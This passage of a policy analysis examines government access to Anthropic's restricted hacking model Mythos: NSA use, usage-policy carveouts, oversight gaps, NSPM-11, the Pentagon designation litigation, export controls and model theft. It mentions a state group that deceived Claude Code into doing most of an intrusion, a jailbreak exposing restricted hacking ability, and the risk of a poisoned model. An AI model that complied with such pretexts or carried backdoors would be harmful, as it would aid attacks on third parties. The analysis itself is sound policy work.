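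*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got full access to the model around 10 June, two months after the announcement, but without clear guidance from the White House. Officials had discussed having the agency coordinate Mythos scans across the federal government (*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, Washington Technology, 2026). Three sources told Reuters that by early July CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was running the model on federal agencies' code, as relayed in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026).

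The delay was serious because two months is a third of a six-month lead, but its cause is less certain. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traced the cuts to President Trump's anger at a former CISA director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The staff losses may have made CISA slow to ask for the model or negotiate terms, but Axios could not establish that the turmoil had caused the delay. The delay is equally consistent with the government putting intelligence first and with CISA being too weak to push for access.

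The NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos by a different route, through the AI Security Institute, the government body that tested the model on the simulated network. The institute has published results, so the British public knows something about what the model can do, but not whether GCHQ runs the model itself or uses it against foreign targets.

CAISI could play a similar role in the United States, but its freedom to publish came into question in June, when a US senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Any such order cannot have been a complete ban, because a month later CAISI and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3's weights are public, so the assessment does not show that CAISI could still report on an American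 model that the public cannot test.

The June executive order gave the NSA a large part in evaluating frontier models, although the agency also wants to use the best hacking models itself. Its director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" after consulting CISA and other offices, and the tests behind the decision are classified. The government may or may not tell developers the results, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In the same article, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label".

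### What the company can see

How much a company can see of an agency's use of its model depends on the type of access the agency has. Defense One listed three possibilities: the NSA could use a model as a service that the company controls, run a version inside a government environment, or receive one for security tests of classified networks.

If the agency uses Anthropic's service, the company's safeguards team can monitor the agency's requests and limit or end its access. The team could in principle notice that a customer was studying an Iranian telephone company's routers, so an intelligence agency has a good reason to avoid this arrangement.

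Classified networks are cut off from the public internet. If a model runs there, Anthropic's ordinary staff cannot read the requests, and monitoring works only if the agency permits it and shares the results. The refusals Anthropic trained into the model would still operate, but the separate classifiers that block hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would work only if somebody installed them. Anthropic has offered the US government special models, called Claude Gov, since at least June 2025, when it said that only people working in classified environments could use them (The Washington Times, 2025).

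The embedded engineers may see far more than the safeguards team, but American secrecy rules forbid them from sharing classified information with colleagues who lack security clearances. The engineers could therefore know that the NSA was preparing to attack a particular network while the Anthropic managers who enforce the usage policy did not.

How the NSA runs Mythos is not public, but the agency appears to have more than one agreement for using it. The official who corrected Warner said the red teams' authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up for defence. When parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June, another source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

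### What the usage policy permits

Read on its own, the main part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* would rule out most of the NSA's foreign hacking. The version in force in November 2026 bans users from finding or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's permission. It also bans tools for intercepting communications and the kind of implant that spies leave behind. It allows tests on a customer's own systems. These rules permit the NSA to red-team American networks but not to search Iran's networks for weaknesses.

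But the policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the limits to the customer's mission and legal powers. The only stated condition is that, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. The clause doesn't list any restrictions that every such contract must keep, and no outsider has to approve the contract.

Anthropic used to describe its exceptions more narrowly. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) said that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting sabotage campaigns or warning of military action. The ban on "malicious cyber operations" stayed in place, and the exceptions applied only to models at what was then a lower level of Anthropic's risk scale.

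Defense One reported in August that the NSA had obtained "carveouts" from Anthropic. The terms are secret. If the reports of offensive preparation are right, then probably either Anthropic has waived its ban on unauthorised hacking for the NSA, or it does not regard legally authorised espionage as "malicious". Neither would contradict its position in its dispute with the Pentagon, where it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons but did not insist on excluding the hacking of foreign governments.

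### Who authorises an operation, and who in Congress hears of it

American law regulates hacking by purpose, even though the same exploit can serve for spying or sabotage. The main rules are these:

| Purpose | Who authorises it | What Congress is told |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a foreign network | The NSA, under a standing presidential order (12333). A special court has a role when collection targets people in the US or requires American companies' help | The intelligence committees must be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities |
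| Disrupting a network as a military operation | The president or the defense secretary; Cyber Command carries it out | The defense committees get written notice of sensitive operations within 48 hours afterwards, and quarterly briefings |
| Covert action, in which the US hides its role | The president, in a written finding | The intelligence committees, or only eight senior members in extraordinary cases |

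Two changes in 2018 made military hacking easier to approve. A classified presidential policy, NSPM-13, let the president delegate more decisions to the defense secretary. A law classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action.

These duties mainly cover operations and programmes, not the software used to prepare them. If Mythos finds a flaw and writes the exploit, the president needs no additional finding, and the 48-hour notice need not mention the model. The intelligence committees can ask about the model, and probably have, but a member who did not know the agency had such a model would have little reason to ask.

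Oversight is also difficult because one person leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, while different congressional committees oversee them. Rudd, who holds both posts, promised in written answers to the Senate before his confirmation to keep "a strategic balance between the distinct roles" (Rudd (2026)). A shared leader can quickly pass a discovery from the NSA to Cyber Command. The intelligence committees may then hear that the NSA used an AI model to find a flaw, while the defense committees hear that Cyber Command disrupted a network. Neither may know that the two events are connected.

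If the official was right, Warner's mistake also shows the limits of secret briefings. Warner is one of the best-informed members of Congress on intelligence and had heard about the test from the NSA's director, yet he came away with the wrong idea of what had happened. Outsiders could correct the story only because an official chose to speak to a journalist.

Kosiba said a human at the agency will always "double-, triple-check" that the use of models complies with the law. This is a worthwhile safeguard against illegal surveillance of Americans, but a legal check does not determine whether a lawful operation is wise, or whether the agency should tell Microsoft about a flaw instead of using it.

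### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump signed a new policy on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, the week of the Financial Times report. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that staff no longer have weaker models than the public.

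Its most important rule for a company like Anthropic requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can stop, degrade or materially modify an AI system that national security staff depend on unless the government knows and approves. An update that made a model refuse more hacking requests would probably count as a material modification. The rule does not prohibit a company from monitoring use, but a company that discovered a violation could no longer switch the model off in response. It could only complain, sue or let the contract expire.

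The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, including for testing or urgent operational needs, and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require agencies to send these reports to Congress.

NSPM-11 also replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI and required extra checks on risky uses. The new memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It also calls for a new governance policy and a classified annex, both due by early September. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in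 *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

That criticism is partly fair. The memorandum suspends no surveillance law and gives the NSA no new power to attack foreign networks. But it leaves enforcement to the people who run the programmes, and its public text contains no rule for handling the flaws that a model finds. The annex may contain one, but nobody outside the government can tell.

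### Adversaries and pre-emption

Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)). The Financial Times' sources made a similar case for the work on offence, saying that America's adversaries will surely use such models too.

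There is good evidence that adversaries use AI for hacking. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told Congress in April that industry analysts had seen hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea use AI over the previous six months. She argued that countries that adopt AI first will gain an advantage over fast followers (Sutton 2026).

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's public programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers told the model that they were doing legitimate security tests, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Its output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. The same month, Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that prompted Qwen, an open-weight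 Chinese model, to write commands for collecting files.

Neither group needed a withheld model. The Chinese group used a commercial product, and the Russian group used a free download. These cases support the claim that rivals will use whatever they can get, and rivals have since gained access to a much better model, Kimi K3. The cases do not show that Chinese or Russian services have a model equal to the best that Anthropic or OpenAI withholds.

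If the worry is that China will use AI to find flaws, the direct answer is to find them first and fix them, as the NSA's red-teaming and CISA's scans both do. That worry does not mean the NSA must also use Mythos for attack, since an American exploit against a Chinese server does not fix a flaw in an American hospital's network.

Offence can still sometimes prevent harm. A spy inside a hacking group's computers may learn whom it plans to attack, and a military unit may be able to disable the group before it attacks. Cyber Command reportedly blocked a Russian propaganda firm's internet access during the 2018 US midterm elections, though the effect was brief. There is no public example involving Mythos.

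U.S. Cyber Command's best-documented preventive work needs no unauthorised access, because host countries invite its teams to look for intruders on their networks. The command says it carried out more than two dozen of these "hunt forward" missions in 2025. A model that reads code and logs quickly could help with them, and the host would benefit directly.

### A private supply, hidden findings and allies

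Access to these models has not been limited to one state. Project Glasswing's June expansion included roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and British agencies had separate access. In November, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped the alliance's operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). Critics can object that a company which withholds a model from the public and supplies it to the NSA has armed one state while claiming to protect everyone, but this is wrong as a description of access in general.

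The objection is stronger when limited to offence. Glasswing's members were supposed to use the model for defence, while the engineers were reportedly at the NSA. No public report describes Anthropic giving another country's intelligence service similar help. If the reports are accurate, defenders in many countries benefit from the model, but one government also gets expert help using it against others.

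It is harder to judge whether the NSA keeps its findings from defenders. No document or named official has identified a flaw that the agency found with Mythos and then either kept secret or disclosed. The agency reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft in 2020, which shows that it sometimes chooses defence. Microsoft also had Mythos and could find some of the same flaws itself, which reduces the harm if the NSA stays silent. Vendors outside Project Glasswing did not have that protection, so they depend more on the equities review, which has exceptions that could cover flaws the NSA found under a confidential contract.

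Allies with their own access to Mythos can run it on their networks and find some of what the NSA might find, but they cannot learn from this whether the NSA has used the model against their ministries. Their fear has a precedent in the 2013 reports that the agency had monitored German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which caused a serious quarrel between the German and American governments. Anthropic can offer allies little reassurance, because its contracts with the NSA are secret and it may be unable to see what the agency asks the model to do.

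## How a government can force access or cut it off

The NSA got Mythos by agreement, yet for much of 2026 the US government was trying to punish the company that made it. When negotiation with an AI company fails, a state has five main tools. Congress wrote most of the American ones for other problems, such as wartime shortages and sabotaged computer parts.

| Tool | Who can order it | What it can demand | Can it be secret? | How a company can contest it |
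|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement pressure | Any agency that buys from the company | New contract terms | Yes, negotiations are usually private | Refuse and lose the business, or sue if the agency retaliates |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The defense secretary, or the head of another agency under a separate law | Removal of the company's products from government systems | Partly, since the government can limit what it discloses | Sue in a federal court; which one depends on the law used |
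| Defense Production Act | The president, who delegates the power to departments | Priority for the government's orders | Not normally, but a contract can be classified | Reject the order on grounds in the regulations, or fight it in court |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | A licence before foreigners get the product | Yes, Commerce can send a private letter to one company | Ask Commerce to reconsider; courts have little power to review the decision |
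| Technical assistance order | In the US, a judge; in Britain, a minister with a judge's approval | Help with an investigation or with access to data | Sometimes in the US, normally in Britain | Ask a court or special tribunal to cancel it |

Designations and export controls cut off someone's access to a model, so they give the state access only if the company gives in to the threat of them. The Defense Production Act and assistance orders might compel a company to work for the state, but no court has ruled on using either to obtain an AI model.

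### The contract terms Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

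Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations by January 2026, so hacking was not in dispute. If similar terms covered Mythos, the NSA needed no new exception to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Anthropic still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated how much AI could reveal about Americans. The Pentagon objected that the two prohibitions were too vague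 to plan around, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

Up to this point, the Pentagon had applied only ordinary procurement pressure. A buyer may insist on its terms and go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic was willing to lose the agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year.

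On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and made two much larger threats. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

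### The designation and the boycott

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was ordering the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

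This boycott was far more dangerous to Anthropic than the lost contract. Amazon and Google, for example, sell services to the military and also supply Anthropic with computing capacity. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under a law known as section 3252. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, secretly add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. The law requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would work and to tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none was available but did not discuss any.

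Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The warning about wartime interference did not hold up in the lawsuit. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude model for use on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot read the Pentagon's requests, change the model or switch it off. The software records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. It could enforce its two prohibitions only as contract terms.

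The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of its model. A supplier could in theory train a model to misbehave in a rare situation that testers would miss. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides when to install it. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust, which the government based largely on the company's public criticism.

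The government's behaviour also undermined its claim. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it was using Mythos in April. That month, an administration official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and that every department except the Pentagon wanted to.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. On 27 August she ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth exceeded his powers under section 3252. The government conceded that no law authorised the boycott. Lin's ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic and choose another supplier.

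The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion notice under that law in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that order and the court's decision of 25 September, which upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

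The judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, emphasised at the May hearing how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised the designation at the hearing and later dissented.

The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary", which is an odd description of an American company that openly insists on contract terms. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. That wording can cover a supplier with no hostile intent, but the court could have found that it did not cover this one. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words pointed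 to different threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Computer and Communications Industry Association similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

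At the start of December, the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. It could not enforce the wider boycott, and civilian agencies could buy from Anthropic. The company got temporary protection in less than a month, but a final ruling in California took six months, about as long as a withheld model stays ahead of open-weight ones. An illegal threat can therefore still work against a company that cannot wait that long.

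### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. The 1950 act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before their other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers. In 2023, President Biden used a different part of the act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests.

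The government would have a fairly strong case for demanding more of something Anthropic already sells, such as computing time on Claude ahead of commercial customers, but a weaker one for making Anthropic remove restrictions. The act's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not provide the item. Anthropic could argue that its two prohibitions are regular terms and that a model retrained to refuse less would be a new product. The government could reply that the terms are hardly fixed, because Anthropic already changes them for selected agencies.

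A supplier may also be able to reject an order for something it makes only for its own use. That exception might protect a model that has never been released outside the company, such as the "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed in August. But Commerce can override these exceptions, and judges might defer to the president in wartime, as the D.C. Circuit did in April.

Even a successful order would give the government less than it needs, because it could secure priority access to an existing model but could not make skilled researchers stay and build the next one.

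### Deciding who else may use a model

In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which roughly 50 already had. The White House refused. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, gives security as one of two reasons, since the model can find and exploit flaws and every new user adds some risk of misuse or theft.

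The administration's other reason was its worry that more users could limit the government's own access. Every request to a model occupies chips in a data centre, and officials including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, believed Anthropic had fewer chips than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

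There is no sign of a formal legal order behind the refusal, so Anthropic had nothing to challenge in court. It also had strong reasons to cooperate, because it was still fighting the Pentagon and negotiating with the White House over federal access to Mythos. The block was temporary. On 2 June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had first proposed.

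An exploit buyer that wants exclusivity pays extra for it. The White House got limited exclusivity from Anthropic by objecting. The White House also had a reason to want this that an exploit buyer does not have, because each new user of a model competes with existing users for the same chips.

A government that demands a model can therefore also demand that others go without it. An intelligence agency could have a further motive, since a software maker with the same model might find and patch flaws that the agency wanted to exploit. No public evidence shows that this motive influenced the White House, but any government that both hacks foreign networks and approves a model's users will have this conflict of interest. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems, so the practice may be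 spreading.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the expansion, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and applied to any foreign person anywhere. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction also covered foreigners working there legally, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

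The reported trigger was a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could give any customer some of the hacking ability Anthropic reserved for Mythos users. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign customers from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Foreign customers' use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. The Biden administration had tried a more formal approach in January 2025, publishing a rule that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, but the underlying law remained, and the June letter relied on it without published criteria.

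Anthropic negotiated with the government, which was probably its best option. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that could easily take longer than negotiating.

The shutdown also affected the government. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. The agency's red teams, which relied on Project Glasswing, lost access too. The NSA employs only US citizens, so a ban on foreigners did not apply to its staff. They apparently lost access because Anthropic had closed the service they shared with everyone else. An agency that ran a copy on its own computers could have kept using the model, which gives agencies a good reason to ask for the weights in future.

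On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* reports that the department did not disclose how many partners there were or how it had chosen them. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Before receiving this relief, and possibly in exchange for it, Anthropic had promised to develop standards for future releases. Fable 5 returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

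The trusted partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. Those who lost access included many of the defenders the programme was meant to help.

The government had a good reason to act quickly if a jailbreak had exposed a dangerous ability. But restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. An order to suspend Fable 5 until Anthropic had fixed the safeguards would have addressed the problem directly and let vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5. Commerce probably used export controls because they were available.

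The directive may also have weakened American influence. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Few countries can afford to train a model like Mythos, but the rest can download one. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 15 days after Fable 5 returned.

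### Apple and the FBI, 2016

Governments have tried before to make a technology company help with hacking. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between guesses. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove these protections so that a computer could try every passcode.

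The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders necessary to carry out their other decisions, in this case a search warrant. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling about a telephone company, judges consider how closely the company receiving the order is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether the government needs its help. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never authorised such an order and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech.

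The order was public, so Apple could argue its case openly. A judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case that month. The FBI found it easier to buy an exploit for the phone from Azimuth Security, so it dropped the California case in March. No higher court decided whether the government can force a company to weaken its own product.

American assistance orders can also be secret. In 2008 a secret appeals court ruled against Yahoo, which had resisted demands for foreign users' communications under a temporary surveillance law. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013. Such orders might cover a user's conversations with an AI model, but they are poorly suited to demanding that the model hack somebody.

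### Britain's order to Apple, 2025

Britain has a more explicit power. Under its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the home secretary can issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to provide data, including by removing encryption. A senior judge has to approve the notice. The company can ask for a review, but it needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

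In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had sent Apple such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them, and reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and challenged the notice in a special tribunal, which refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

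In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand. In October the press reported a new notice limited to British users. Apple's response had already left people in Britain with less protection against thieves and foreign spies, while customers elsewhere kept the feature. As with the June directive, a government had tried to control a product, and the company's withdrawal of it harmed the government's own citizens.

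### Demanding a general capability

An order for a model like Mythos would differ from the FBI's order to Apple, which named one phone, so a judge could compare Apple's burden with the evidence that might be on it. A model can be used against many targets, so an agency could obtain it to investigate a terrorist and use it the following week against a foreign ministry.

The difference is partly one of degree, because prosecutors wanted Apple's help with about a dozen other iPhones at the time, and Apple warned that they would ask to reuse the software. But the order would have let Apple keep the software on its own premises and delete it afterwards. An agency that received a model's weights could copy them, and a court could not easily confirm that it had deleted every copy.

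Apple also had to create something new, while Anthropic already has the model, so Anthropic would have a weaker argument about burden unless the government also wanted the company to retrain the model to refuse less. The All Writs Act would still be of little use for foreign espionage, because it supports an existing court matter and most foreign hacking never involves a court.

A judge could issue a narrower order, requiring Anthropic to search on its own computers for a way into one named device and give investigators only the result. That would resemble the Apple order, and the judge could set a target and a deadline. The government would still end up with a secret flaw that might affect millions of other people's devices. An order for the weights would let it find many more flaws, with no judge considering each use.

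### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request necessary help. Anyone who obstructs the work can face prosecution or up to 15 days' detention.

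American officials often cite the law as proof that any Chinese company must hand over whatever the state wants. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, disputed this in 2018 with an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun. Zhong Lun's lawyers argued that the law did not authorise the state to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment and did not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. They relied partly on the phrase "in accordance with law" and on the law's promise to protect legitimate rights.

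Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that this reading missed the main problem. He argued that the state can pressure a company whatever the text permits, and that Chinese courts are not independent enough to stop it. His argument is more convincing, because in the Log4j case the Chinese authorities punished Alibaba Cloud for failing to make a report that the published rules only encouraged. But it also makes the National Intelligence Law weaker evidence than American officials suggest, because Beijing would have much the same power without it.

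The duty to help is broad enough to cover using a private model to search for software flaws, and perhaps handing over the model's weights. No public case shows Beijing using the law for either purpose. Beijing would gain little by using the law on Kimi K3, which anyone can download. The law would matter more for a stronger model that a Chinese company kept private. Beijing could also stop its companies from releasing future models, which would hurt countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models in case Washington cuts off access to American ones.

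The US government also exceeded its legal powers in 2026, as its concession about the boycott shows. But Anthropic could sue the defense secretary, get the evidence published and win an injunction within a month, which a Chinese company could not realistically do against the Ministry of State Security.

### The case for these powers and the lack of rules

The America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon after the California ruling. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor essential to the military keeps control over lawful uses. As a practical example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a prohibition.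 No commander would want to depend on that call. Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected governments also answer to voters for their wars.

This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, and perhaps for giving the government priority in an emergency. It does not justify the boycott, which would have punished Anthropic even after the Pentagon stopped using Claude. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if, as Amodei argued, the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.

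The stronger objection is that there are no rules for using these powers on AI models. Hegseth announced the designation before his department had written its reasons. The White House published no criteria when it blocked 70 organisations, and neither did Commerce when it restricted two models and later chose who could regain access to one. The voluntary testing of new models before release does not supply such rules, because it does not limit what the government may do with the results.

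Governments sometimes need to act before they can explain why. They could still give the company written reasons within days, set an expiry date on the order and let a judge review classified evidence in private. Britain's notices are too secret, but a judge must at least approve them in advance.

Unpredictable powers also discourage companies from cooperating. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before announcing it. A company that expects such a briefing to lead to a boycott or a sudden ban has a reason to brief officials later or tell them less.

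## Theft of exploits, models and findings

A state that can neither negotiate nor compel access to a withheld model may try to steal it. A list of the flaws the model has found would also be valuable, and might be enough without the model.

| What the thief takes | What it lets the thief do | How long it stays useful | Whether the owner can undo the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished exploit | Attack one product without having to find the flaw | Until the targets install a patch | Partly, by telling the product's maker, which also ends the owner's own use |
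| A list of unpatched flaws | Attack many products, after writing the exploits | For each flaw, until the targets install its patch | Partly, by hurrying the patches |
| Use of the model through someone's account | Find new flaws and write exploits, within the account's limits | Until the developer notices and closes the account | Mostly, but the thief keeps what the model has already produced |
| The weights | Use the model in private and retrain it to refuse less, given enough chips | Indefinitely, though the advantage fades as rivals catch up | No |

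All four thefts leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice for years.

Thieves have targeted lists of unpatched flaws before. In September 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a privileged account to read 185 private reports in its bug tracker, 53 of them about severe flaws. Mozilla had released fixes for 43 of those before the intruder saw them. The other ten were still usable, three of them for more than four months, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one to attack Firefox users.

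Anthropic's list was far longer, and in April 2026 almost none of the flaws on it had a patch. A thief with the detailed reports could have skipped the search for flaws and started writing exploits. Anthropic could have limited the damage only by persuading many software makers to release patches faster.

### The NSA's stolen Windows tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. On 14 April 2017 it released a batch of Windows tools that exploited eight flaws. *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (Schneier, 2017) reports that Microsoft had already patched three of them and had fixed another in 2014 after someone used it in an attack. Microsoft fixed the other four only after the NSA reported them in early 2017. Dates in the files suggest the theft took place in 2012 or 2013, though a thief could have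 copied old files later. Schneier presumes Russia was responsible, but no court has established who the Shadow Brokers were.

The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, which could take over a Windows computer across a network without the user doing anything. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. On 7 January 2017, the Shadow Brokers had advertised dozens of tools for auction. Five weeks later, Microsoft cancelled its monthly patch release for the first time. It issued the fix on 14 March.

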